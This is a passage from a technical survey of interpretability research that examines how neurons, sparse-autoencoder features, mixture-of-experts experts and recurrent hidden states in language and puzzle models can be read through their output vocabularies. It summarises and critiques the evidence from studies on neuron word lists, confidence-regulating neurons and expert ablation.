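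A model may also have no backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the connections that four models use to distinguish living from non-living things, then searched the rest of each network for a replacement. It found almost nothing that could do the task, though the search could have missed a backup spread thinly over many connections.

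## Feed-forward neurons and learned features read as words

When Rushing and Nanda masked a head in Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last layer often made up for much of what was lost. GPT-2 Small has 36,864 neurons and 144 heads, but neurons are easier to read in one respect, because each neuron always adds the same vector in varying amounts, while a head can add a different vector on every input.

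Let $x$ be the input to a feed-forward block, $k_i$ the weights with which neuron $i$ reads it, and $v_i$ the vector that the neuron writes. Leaving out constants, the block's output is

$$\text{FFN}(x)=\sum_i m_i\,v_i,\qquad m_i=f(x\cdot k_i).$$

The activation $m_i$ is a single number that depends on the text, while $v_i$ is fixed after training. Multiplying $v_i$ by the unembedding matrix gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and sorting the tokens by score gives a word list for the neuron without any input text. On a particular input, the neuron adds $m_i\,(v_i\cdot u_w)$ to the logit of token $w$, if we ignore normalization and later layers. If a token has a score of 0.5 and the activation is 3, its logit rises by 1.5, which multiplies its probability relative to a token with a score of zero by about 4.5.

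A negative activation reverses a neuron's word list, so the neuron promotes the tokens at the bottom. This hardly matters in GPT-2, whose activations never fall far below zero. But Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use gated neurons, whose activation is the product of two numbers computed from the input and can be strongly negative. A gated neuron therefore has two word lists, one for each sign of its activation.

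### What the lists contain

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns in such lists. They used GPT-2 Small and WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text with whole words as tokens, and drew ten neurons at random from each layer. The students examined each neuron's 30 highest-scoring tokens and described any pattern shared by at least four of those tokens. One GPT-2 neuron's list included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi", and another's included "which", "whose", "whom" and "wherein".

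The students matched 55.1% of the tokens to a pattern in WikiLM and 36.7% in GPT-2. People also find patterns in noise, so Geva and colleagues included random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones. The students matched 22.7% of the tokens from these vectors in WikiLM and 16% in GPT-2. In WikiLM, the only patterns in the random lists were names, which make up a large part of that model's vocabulary. The real lists probably contain more patterns than the students noticed, since some take specialist knowledge to spot and the tokens come without context. But the students found no pattern for most of the tokens in GPT-2's lists, and even a neuron with a clear theme can have many unrelated tokens in its list.

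Reading a whole block at once works much worse. Excluding patterns of punctuation and very common words, the students could match only 19.7% of the top tokens for complete feed-forward outputs in WikiLM and 11.8% in GPT-2. A block's output is the sum of thousands of weighted vectors, and a few very large ones can dominate it.

Geva and colleagues also used the scores to study how a token reaches first place in the model's ranking. In a 24-layer GPT-2, they took the ten neurons that added the longest vectors at each step. When a token rose to first place and stayed there, these neurons gave it an average score of 1.3, and the highest of the ten scores averaged 8.5. When a token lost first place, its average score was only 0.1. Tokens seem to lose first place mainly because neurons promote other tokens, rather than because they push the leading token down. In the last two layers, however, the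 neurons gave the leading token strongly negative scores. This fits McGrath and colleagues' finding that late feed-forward blocks often lower the logit of the top prediction.

### Using the lists to reduce toxic text

If a neuron promotes the words on its list, switching it on should change what the model writes. Geva and colleagues searched GPT-2's lists for harmless themes, with words such as "safe" and "thank", and picked ten neurons in under five minutes. They held these neurons' activations at 3 while the model continued 1,225 prompts that tend to produce extremely toxic text. An automatic grader scored the continuations. Perplexity, in the last column, measures how poorly the model predicts ordinary text.

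| Method | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 unchanged | 58.5% | 21.7 |
| Ten neurons picked by hand | 30.8% | 25.3 |
| Ten neurons picked by an automatic toxicity score | 52.7% | 23.8 |
| Self-debiasing | 37.2% | 23.9 |
| Blocking a list of banned words | 46.9% | not given |

Self-debiasing, an earlier method, lowers the probability of words that become more likely when the prompt asks for toxic text. The hand-picked neurons reduced toxicity more but also damaged the model's predictions more. Their advantage over the automatically chosen neurons suggests that the content of the lists matters, since both sets contain ten neurons held at the same value. But the hand-picked neurons also disrupted the model more, which may have reduced toxicity simply by making the text drift off topic.

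### Neurons that change confidence without promoting words

Some neurons have a large effect but no useful word list. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied the entropy neurons mentioned earlier with frozen normalization. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over the tokens, so higher entropy means less confidence. They focused on the last layer, where a neuron's output goes straight to the output head, with no later layer to respond to it.

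They found these neurons by looking for long output vectors that have nearly the same cosine similarity with every token's unembedding column. Such a vector raises or lowers all the logits by similar amounts, which barely changes the softmax output. Training penalizes large weights, so a long vector with so little apparent effect must be useful in some other way.

The unembedding matrix of GPT-2 Small turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits. Stolfo and colleagues used a singular value decomposition to rank the 768 input directions by how strongly the matrix amplifies them. The amplification drops almost to zero at around the 755th direction, so the remaining dozen or so have little direct effect on the logits. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively into these remaining directions, which still count towards the normalization divisor.

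A small example shows what this does to the probabilities. Suppose the stream is (8, 4, 1, 0) and normalization divides it by its length, 9. The unembedding matrix multiplies the first three normalized numbers by 4.5 to give the logits of tokens A, B and C, and ignores the fourth. An entropy neuron then adds (0, 0, 0, 12) to the stream, which increases its length to 15.

| | Neuron silent | Neuron active |
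|---|---|---|
| Logits of A, B and C | 4, 2, 0.5 | 2.4, 1.2, 0.3 |
| Probabilities | 85.8%, 11.6%, 2.6% | 70.2%, 21.2%, 8.6% |
| Entropy | 0.69 bits | 1.14 bits |
| Loss if A is correct | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Loss if C is correct | 3.65 | 2.45 |

A remains the top prediction, but the model gives it a lower probability. This increases the loss slightly when A is correct and reduces it much more when C is correct.

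Stolfo and colleagues tested this mechanism in GPT-2 Small. They set one neuron at a time to its average activation over 25,600 tokens of web text and measured how much the loss changed, first with the divisor allowed to change and then with it frozen at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, freezing the divisor made no significant difference. For six entropy neurons, it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. Stolfo and colleagues call the effect that remains with the divisor frozen the direct effect, whereas Baroni and colleagues also include the effect of the change in the divisor.

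The researchers found similar neurons in models from the Pythia, Phi, Gemma and Llama families, up to 7 billion parameters, though the strength of the effect varied. Llama uses RMSNorm, so the mechanism doesn't depend on LayerNorm in particular.

One of the strongest is neuron 2378 in GPT-2 Small's last layer. When Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at its average, the loss fell slightly on tokens the model predicted well and rose on some it got confidently wrong. The neuron therefore works as a hedge, as in the example. It is especially active on repeated text, where the model can become very confident by copying. When 100 tokens appeared twice in a row, capping the neuron during the second copy reduced the entropy by up to 70%.

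Induction heads, which find the earlier copy, help activate this neuron. Forcing head 5.1 to attend only to the first token greatly reduced the neuron's activation. Doing the same to heads 5.5 and 6.9, which also belong to the name-completion circuit, reduced it further only when 5.1 was disabled too. Measuring only these heads' direct contributions to the logits would not show this effect, because the effect passes through a neuron that has almost no direct attribution itself.

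Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that change each token's logit according to how common the token is. Neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia-410M promotes rare tokens and suppresses common ones. This moves the model's predictions closer to the overall token frequencies in its training text, because the model would otherwise predict common tokens even more often than they occur. The top of this neuron's word list would presumably look like a jumble of rare tokens, even though the neuron has a clear function. In 2022, Geva and colleagues found similar groups of neurons in the upper layers, which promoted unlikely tokens and left the leading prediction in place. An unreadable list is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has no describable function.

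### Features from sparse autoencoders

Many researchers now study learned features instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activation vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a feature with an encoder vector, which determines when the feature is active, and a decoder vector, which the feature adds to the sum.

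A decoder vector can go through the unembedding matrix just as a neuron's output vector can, but the resulting list often consists of word fragments with no common theme, particularly in early layers. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, put part of the blame on the later layers, which the direct projection leaves out. Their method estimates what those layers do with the feature. For a decoder vector $v$ at layer $\ell$, the token scores are

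$$s = W_U^{\top}\Big[\prod_{k>\ell}\,(I+J^k)\Big]\,v .$$

Each $J^k$ is a Jacobian, a matrix that maps a small change in a later block's input to the resulting change in its output. The identity matrix $I$ represents the part of the stream that passes the block unchanged. Keeping only the identity terms gives the ordinary direct projection.

Suppose a feature adds (2, 0) to the stream, where the first number raises token A and the second raises token B. A later block responds by adding (−1.8, 1). The direct projection of (2, 0) lists A, but the output head receives (0.2, 1), which favours B. The method can therefore account for both the erasure that Janiak and colleagues found and the new content that later layers add in response.

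Lee and colleagues run the same calculation backwards from the encoder vector to find the inputs that trigger a feature. They carry the vector back through the earlier layers to the embeddings, then look for replacements for the current token that would shift the embedding most nearly in the resulting direction.

They tested both readings on features from four models, using lists of 25 tokens. For the trigger score, they took the tokens that activate the feature most strongly in real sentences and calculated the share that were on the list. For the output score, they forced the feature on after 100 neutral openings such as "Findings show that", took the 25 tokens whose rank rose most, and counted how many were on the list.

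| Model | Triggers, direct | Triggers, Query Lens | Outputs, direct | Outputs, Query Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 7.8% | 39.3% | 12.6% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-270M | 0.7% | 21.8% | 6.1% | 10.6% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1.7% | 14.1% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 1.9% | 21.7% | 8.3% | 9.4% |

The gain is large for triggers but modest for outputs, and in the last two models the confidence intervals for the output scores overlap. A simpler method, which raises the feature's activation to a fixed value and records which logits go up, came close on outputs. At its best setting it scored 8.9% in Qwen-3-1.7B, though the best setting differed between models.

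Even the better lists missed at least five in six of the tokens that a feature promoted most. The overlap was still well above chance, since two random sets of 25 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary would share about 0.05% of their members. But a reader who uses the list to describe a feature's effect on the output will miss most of the specific words. The Jacobians also describe only small changes around a reference input, while forcing a feature on can be a large change.

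Query Lens helped most for features many layers before the end of the model. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues, a trained correction for drift, did no better on outputs than direct projection. Lee and colleagues attribute this to its training on complete residual streams, which contain many active features at once and look quite different from a single decoder vector. GPT-5-nano rated, on a scale of 0 to 10, how far each list kept to one theme. Query Lens scored higher in all four models, and for decoder vectors in Qwen-3-1.7B it scored 6.96 against 5.06. The rating measures how readable a list is, not whether it is right.

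Lee and colleagues also propose that each later layer reads features only through its own small set of directions. For every pair of layers in GPT-2 Small, they fitted a simplified linear map from 1,000 features in the earlier layer to the later layer's responses. The column spaces of these maps, which contain the responses, overlapped much more when the maps ended at the same layer than when they ended at different ones. However, this overlap is mainly evidence that a layer tends to write in the same directions whatever the source of the feature, and is weaker evidence about which directions it reads.

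### Do neurons mix unrelated concepts?

Researchers turned to learned features largely because neurons seemed to be polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons represents each concept with a combination of neurons, so each neuron helps represent several concepts. If this is right, a neuron's word list should often mix words from different concepts.

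Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, start from this view and try to separate the mixture. They use kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a vector strongly affects a few tokens and barely affects the others. Scores that follow a bell curve have a kurtosis of 3, while a vector that raises the scores of one token in a hundred and doesn't change the rest has a kurtosis of 98. Neurons that earlier research had tied to a single concept tend to have high kurtosis. The median such neuron was at the 90th percentile for its layers in Llama-2-7B and at the 95th in OLMo-7B.

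Avrahamy and colleagues' method, ROTATE, turns a neuron's vector towards nearby directions with higher kurtosis. It then blocks the tokens it has found and searches again, 50 times per vector. Each resulting direction, which they call a vocabulary channel, has its own word list. To test the channels, they had a language model describe each channel of the neuron's input weights and write texts that did or did not match the description. A channel passed if the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more than the others did. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, 46–71% of the channels passed, compared with 34–49% for the best lists of sparse-autoencoder features for the same neurons.

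The channels evidently capture more of what activates a neuron than one description does. But they can't show whether neurons mix unrelated concepts, because a search that blocks each channel it finds before looking for the next will return many channels for almost any neuron. For example, a neuron for food and drink could easily yield separate channels for coffee and burgers.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation and that most neurons make sense on their own. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an earlier project that Cammarata started at OpenAI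 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

Cammarata attributes much of the apparent mixing to neurons starting with one meaning and expanding to related ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the final set of inputs might think they were unrelated, since "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy". In other cases, the connection is in the output. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to respond to unrelated texts, but the next word in many of them was "boat". The analysis tool missed this because it examined only the preceding text.

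Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job, such as whether similar idioms in two languages are one job or two. A critic who draws narrower categories could report a much lower figure for the same neurons.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) make the point about outputs more systematically. They read neurons' output vectors with the J-lens, which, like Query Lens, uses Jacobians. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist, a connection that isn't obvious from the inputs or from an automated description of when the neuron activates. Because the neuron's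 activation is negative, "John" appears in the list for the reversed vector, and someone reading only the ordinary list would miss it.

In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that their meaning stayed roughly the same across most of the model. If that holds widely, representational drift is less of an obstacle to reading neurons than the logit lens results suggested. Facts do seem to be spread across many neurons, since making the model get one wrong usually required changing many of them, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

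This answers only part of the case for superposition. "Polysemantic" originally described what makes a neuron fire, and the "John" neuron does fire on unrelated subjects. It is reasonable to treat a neuron as having one meaning when studying what it adds to a prediction, but not when using it as a detector for password cracking.

Much of the argument since then has been about how many neurons matter at a time. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward blocks. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those blocks raised the loss by 2.9%. Given written descriptions of neurons, a judge model could tell texts that activated a neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy. Random text is a fairly easy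 comparison, however, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

The pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, with the same allowance of 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number of neurons per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The test of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had left out one block that processes every token. With that block included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons.

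Even if every word list had a single clear theme, nobody could explain a prediction by reading 286,000 of them. These counts don't show whether any given neuron mixes concepts, and inneratom-ai have yet to test the 90% claim itself.

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) objects that the choice of prompts affects how interpretable neurons appear. One purpose of this research is to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, where a neuron that looks simple on ordinary text may not be simple.

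A more practical test is whether neurons are useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, with no further training. The selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour with the neurons' output vectors, as Geva and colleagues had done with GPT-2, worked about as well as trained methods.

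## Single experts in mixture-of-experts models

A prediction that depends on hundreds of thousands of neurons would be easier to explain if the neurons came in meaningful groups. Mixture-of-experts models already divide their neurons into small feed-forward blocks called experts. Each layer has many experts and a router that selects a few of them for each token. OLMoE, an open model, has 16 layers of 64 experts, and Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers of 128. Both use eight experts per token in each layer.

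The router multiplies the token's hidden state by a matrix to get one score per expert, converts the scores into weights with a softmax, and keeps the $k$ experts with the largest weights. If $u$ is the residual stream after the attention block, the stream after the whole layer is

$$h = u + \sum_{j} S_j(u) + \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }k} g_i\,E_i(u),$$

leaving out normalization. Each $E_i$ is a routed expert and $g_i$ its weight. The $S_j$ are shared experts, which process every token. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024) uses them to hold common knowledge, so that the routed experts can specialize. OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B have none.

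Because the layer's output is a sum, a researcher can easily keep one routed expert and drop the rest. Setting an expert's output to zero is also less arbitrary than doing the same to an attention head, since most experts already contribute nothing to any given token. But a model that always uses six experts per token has never run with only one.

### The stream plus its top expert

Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Lens*, a paper they first presented at a workshop in 2025, extended the logit lens to single experts. They mainly studied DeepSeekMoE, which has two shared and 64 routed experts per layer and uses six of the routed ones. At each layer, they added the output of the highest-weighted expert to the stream and applied the output head:

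$$\text{Norm}\big(u + g_1E_1(u)\big)\,W_U .$$

They compared this with the same readout for all six experts and with the ordinary logit lens reading of the layer. Their printed formula adds $u$ to a layer output that already contains it, but their description matches the sum above. One test sentence, about what language-modelling performance depends on, ended at "the data available for this". Across layers, the top expert and the stream together decoded to roughly the same next word as the complete layer. In some layers, the hidden states with one expert and with six had a cosine similarity as high as 0.95.

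Chaudhari and colleagues also ran the model with one routed expert per layer instead of six. They report that perplexity rose by only 5% across their three domains, English, French and code. However, their plot shows the logarithm of perplexity. If the 5% refers to the logarithm, a perplexity of 10 would have risen by 12%. They conclude that a single expert closely approximates the full set and suggest pruning the others to save computation.

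### What the stream contributes without any expert

The similarity of 0.95 is weaker evidence than it looks, because both hidden states contain the same stream. Suppose the stream is (10, 0, 0), the top expert adds (0, 1, 0) and the other five together add (0, 0, 3). The top expert's output has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with the combined output of all six. With the stream included, the two states are (10, 1, 0) and (10, 1, 3), and their similarity is 0.96, but the stream alone already has a similarity of 0.95 with the state that includes all six experts.

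The decoded words have the same problem. In the second half of GPT-2, the logit lens usually gives something close to the final prediction. If DeepSeekMoE behaves similarly, adding almost any small vector to the stream would leave the top word unchanged. Decoding the stream alone, or with another expert's output in place of the top expert's, would test this. Chaudhari and colleagues reported neither result.

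The perplexity test is better evidence, because every later layer had to work with the reduced output. But attention still ran normally, and reducing the number of routed experts usually leaves the shared experts on. *DeepSeekMoE* reports that disabling the shared expert raised the loss, so these experts matter. Measuring how much the top expert contributed would require a comparison run with no routed experts, or with a random expert in place of the top one.

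OLMoE has no shared experts, and its performance drops much more when it uses fewer experts per token. *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation* (2026) reports its perplexity and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, under this condition.

| Experts per token | Perplexity, weights as in training | MMLU, weights as in training | Perplexity, weights rescaled |
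|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (normal) | 10.89 | 53.9 | not tested |
| 4 | 15.28 | 48.8 | 27,852 |
| 2 | 55.66 | 36.3 | 105,420 |

Even with two experts left, perplexity is five times its normal value. The two models differ in more than their shared experts, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of those experts, but the 5% figure doesn't hold for mixture-of-experts models in general.

The last column shows how much the router weights matter. OLMoE takes its softmax over all 64 experts, so the weights of the selected ones need not add up to 1. If the two largest are 0.10 and 0.08, rescaling them to add up to 1 raises the first to 0.56, and its expert writes a vector 5.6 times as long as in training. This ruins the model's predictions, even though the same two experts are running.

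*Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) describes a milder version of the problem in two larger models. Halving the number of active experts and rescaling the weights over those that remained lowered the models' scores on one test by 6.6 and 4.2 points. Computing the weights over a larger set of experts, while still running only half, nearly eliminated the loss. A readout that includes the residual stream also depends on which experts the weights are computed over, because the weight determines how large the expert's vector is relative to the stream.

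### Reading an expert by itself

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, remove the stream from the readout by projecting an expert's output alone. They use direct logit attribution with a first-order linearization of the final normalization. Taken literally, this replaces the normalization with its slope at the final stream $r$. If normalization simply divides by length, an expert's vector $v$ becomes

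$$\frac{1}{\lVert r\rVert}\left(v-\frac{r\cdot v}{\lVert r\rVert^2}\,r\right).$$

A frozen divisor gives only the first term, $v/\lVert r\rVert$. The second term accounts for how $v$ changes the stream's length. For $c_1$ in the two-number example near the start, the linearized reading is (0.26, −0.19), which shows the fall in B's logit that the frozen reading does not.

To find out what an expert does, Herbst and colleagues looked for the text on which its weighted output, $g_i E_i$, has the largest norm. The weight alone is not enough, because the router can select an expert whose output is close to zero. The table shows examples from OLMoE, from an early layer to the last, taken from the paper and the case studies in *The Expert Strikes Back*. Layers and experts are numbered from zero.

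| Expert | Where it is most active | Tokens it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | "amine" in "glutamine" | "iaz", "endar", "uba" |
| 4.3 | patents and legal documents | "patents", "applications", "inventor" |
| 9.60 | fragments of Asian and African names | "ahi" after "iy", "ahan" after "uru" |
| 14.59 | role-playing games | "raid", "spell", "class" |
| 15.17 | mathematical notation in LaTeX | closing braces |

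Herbst and colleagues describe expert 1.57 as helping to build rare chemical terms, but the fragments it promotes don't look chemical. They caution that projections from early layers are noisy, and noise is the more likely explanation for the mismatch.

### Are experts easier to interpret?

A language model wrote a one-sentence description of each expert from 20 of its most active passages and the three tokens it promoted most at each peak. A second model then used the description to try to distinguish ten other passages where the expert was active from ten where different experts in the layer were active. Most experts scored above 0.8 on F1, which combines precision and recall. Some failures came from descriptions that were too narrow. For example, one expert that responds to ordinary verbs after words like "will" scored 0.18 because its description mentioned verbs of achievement and overcoming.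 All the passages come from the 40 strongest found in two million tokens, so even a good description may not fit what an expert usually does.

Herbst and colleagues also compared the neurons inside experts with those of dense models, which use one full feed-forward block per layer. They chose 58 concepts, such as nouns, fractions in LaTeX and function definitions in code, and trained classifiers to recognize each one using 1 to 64 neurons. The best single neuron often did almost as well as 64 in experts, but much worse in dense models. OLMoE did better than the dense OLMo-7B, which uses seven times as many parameters per token. Models with sparser routing also did better than Mixtral, which uses a quarter of its experts at a time.

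The test probably accounts for part of this advantage. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues kept the best classifier from any layer, or from any expert in any layer. They could therefore choose from 1,024 experts with about a million neurons in OLMoE, compared with 32 blocks and about 350,000 neurons in OLMo-7B. They also tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it. If 95% of those tokens were examples of the concept, a classifier that labeled every token positive would get an F1 of 0.97. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router acts as a first filter, but don't report how well the router's choice alone would have scored.

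To check the labels, the researchers used the descriptions to generate sentences with a trigger word, which should activate the expert, and a target word, which the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". They tested ten random experts in each of three OLMoE layers, with 20 sentences per expert. In most cases, the expert was the largest contributor to the target in its layer, or at least among the top eight.

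Ranking first is good evidence, but ranking in the top eight means little. OLMoE uses eight of the 64 experts in each layer, and the rest contribute exactly zero, so a selected expert ranks in the top eight whenever it raises the target's logit at all. The control is also weak, since it shows only that the router doesn't always select these experts. On sentences written for other experts, the router left out the tested expert 80% of the time, but it leaves out the average expert 87.5% of the time.

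Herbst and colleagues also argue that late experts perform narrow tasks rather than cover broad subjects. They divided the vocabulary into as few as 10 and as many as 5,000 clusters, and measured how much the tokens each expert promotes differ from the layer's average. For the LaTeX expert, the score rose from 0.05 with 10 clusters to 0.35 with 5,000. A rise like this is hard to avoid, because splitting a cluster can't reduce the measured difference. The low score with 10 clusters is more informative, though at least one of those clusters consists of word stems rather than words on a subject like biology.

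### Restoring and removing experts

Herbst and colleagues never removed an expert, although they call their sentence test causal. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) intervened on single experts in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*. They used prompts such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in" and measured the logit of "Virginia" minus that of a wrong answer, "Milan". They added noise to the subject's embeddings and then restored one layer's feed-forward output, or one expert's share of it, at the last token. For a single expert, they added its weighted output in the normal run minus its weighted output in the noisy run, which cancels anything the expert outputs in both runs.

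The table gives the average recovery on 128 facts that had played no part in choosing the layer or the expert.

| What was restored | Qwen3-30B-A3B, layer 44 | Mixtral-8x7B, layer 19 |
|---|---|---|
| All the layer's experts | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| One frequently used expert | +0.46 | +0.10 |
| That expert, minus the average of other active experts | +0.40 | −0.18 |

In Qwen3, one expert accounted for about half of the layer's effect. Its advantage over the other active experts shrank to 0.19 when all their vectors had the same length. Restoring its output from an unrelated fact had almost no effect (−0.03), so the vector carried something specific to the fact being tested. However, restoring the expert never made the right answer the model's top prediction.

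In Mixtral, the chosen expert did worse than its partner. Restoring the two experts the router had selected worked better than restoring random pairs, by 0.30 on average, so the pair is the smallest unit the evidence supports. Lu and colleagues kept the router's choices fixed and didn't rescale the weights. Their results therefore describe what each expert contributed in that run, not how the model would perform if the router could choose a replacement.

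An expert's word list can also correctly describe its effect even when the model rarely uses that expert. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, trained a small model with 8,192 experts, each equivalent to a single neuron with a fixed output vector. For about 15% of the experts, the top ten words came from one clear category. On suitable prompts, blocking an expert for time words lowered the probability of time words by 33.7%, and blocking one for place names lowered the probability of place names by 23.2%. Blocking a random expert had no effect. Blocking an expert for numbers also had no effect, because the router rarely selected it for the prompts used. Pushing the router towards a number expert raised the probability of number words by 63%.

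### Paths through several layers

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, doubt that a single expert is the right unit to interpret. They found that the tokens sent to a single expert have little in common, while tokens that share a top expert at each of nine successive layers form coherent groups. One group in gpt-oss-20b contains "overseas" and two Chinese words that mean the same. This conflicts less with Herbst and colleagues' results than it seems to, because an expert can receive varied tokens and still have a consistent effect on the output. The LaTeX expert, for example, receives tokens of all kinds but mostly promotes closing braces.

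In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) tested whether such paths affect what a model writes. In each of 16 middle layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, they identified the expert that most often ranked first for words about religion, then forced the router to include those experts on neutral prompts. At a weight of 0.42, about what a top expert normally gets, religious words became 3.45 times as likely, although the increase on a separate word list was not statistically significant. A weight of 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, had no effect. Random experts had no such effect at any weight.

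With a much stronger push, a path built from Chinese religious words raised the probability of English religious words from 0.12% to 0.83%, but the text the model wrote hardly changed. The same method had no effect on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Athmaram and colleagues suspect that no single expert in that model has enough influence over a topic, because it has many small experts and shared ones that are always active.

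## States that affect the answer but do not read out

An expert or neuron can affect a model's output even if its word list looks like noise, as entropy neurons do when they change the model's confidence. The same is true of much larger parts of a model, including a whole hidden state, and of vectors that researchers add. In such cases the component may not contain the answer, or may contain it in a form that the output head cannot use.

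### Two hidden states in a puzzle solver

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), published in 2025, is a network of 27 million parameters that solves puzzles such as Sudoku by revising its answer repeatedly. For every cell of the grid it keeps two vectors of 512 numbers, one in a low-level state $z_L$ and one in a high-level state $z_H$. With $x$ for the embedded puzzle, the updates are

$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L + z_H + x), \qquad z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_L + z_H),$$

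where $f_L$ and $f_H$ are small transformers. In each step, the model updates $z_L$ twice and $z_H$ once, then does the same again. The output head then turns $z_H$ into one digit per cell. The model takes up to 16 such steps, and $z_L$ can affect the output only through $z_H$.

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, put both states through the output head for one hard Sudoku. $z_H$ decoded to the model's current solution, while $z_L$ decoded to a grid that broke the rules (its third row had three 4s) and did not reproduce the clues.

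Jolicoeur-Martineau concluded that HRM's biological idea of fast and slow levels of thought was unnecessary. On this view, $z_H$ is the "proposed solution" and $z_L$ is a "latent reasoning feature", roughly an answer and a scratchpad. The model needs the scratchpad to store how it reached its answer. Without a separate place for the answer, it would have to store the answer in the scratchpad too.

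This view led to the Tiny Recursive Model, which uses one two-layer network for both updates and solves 87.4% of a set of very hard Sudokus, compared with 55.0% for HRM. Its accuracy fell to 71.9% with a single state and to 77.6% with seven states, one for the answer and six for the scratchpad.

These scores are a good reason to use two states, but neither they nor the failed readout shows what $z_L$ contains. Training applies the output head to $z_H$ after every step and compares the result with the correct solution, but it never applies the head to $z_L$. $z_L$ could therefore hold the complete solution in a different code and still decode to nonsense.

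In HRM, $z_L$ seems to hold most of the solution. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, trained linear probes on $z_L$ and $z_H$. At the last step, a probe on $z_L$ identified the digit currently in a cell with 90.9% accuracy, compared with 98.9% for $z_H$. Probes for whether that digit clashed with another in its row were about 88% accurate on both states.

Rodrigues and Kang then removed the directions the probes had found, which did no more damage than removing random directions. This is weak evidence that the model ignores the information, because probes for the same property found somewhat different directions (similarity about 0.71) when trained from different random seeds, so removing one direction probably leaves much of the information in others. Similarly, removing the 50 most active sparse-autoencoder features lowered Sudoku accuracy by 3.6 points,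 and removing 50 random ones lowered it by 3.4.

### Zeroing and swapping the states

Rodrigues and Kang also intervened on each state as a whole, either setting it to zero or replacing it with the same state from another puzzle. They did this in separate versions of HRM trained on Sudoku and on 30 × 30 mazes. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of correct cells for Sudoku (normally about 80%) and in the share of outputs with a valid path from start to goal for mazes (normally 92–94%).

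| Intervention | Sudoku, $z_H$ | Sudoku, $z_L$ | Maze, $z_H$ | Maze, $z_L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero at every step | −19.3 | −19.3 | −32.5 | −8.5 |
| Zero at the last step only | −26.0 | −1.0 at most | −38.5 | −4.5 at most |
| Another puzzle's state at step 4 | −60.6 | −2.3 | −0.8 | −43.2 |
| Another puzzle's state at the last step | −66.7 | −0.1 | −26 | −43 to −56 |

On Sudoku, the unreadable state is as necessary as the readable one. Zeroing either state throughout leaves 62.5% of cells correct. A plain single-pass transformer of the same size gets about 62% of cells correct and solves almost no puzzles completely, so zeroing either state removes nearly all the benefit of repeated revision.

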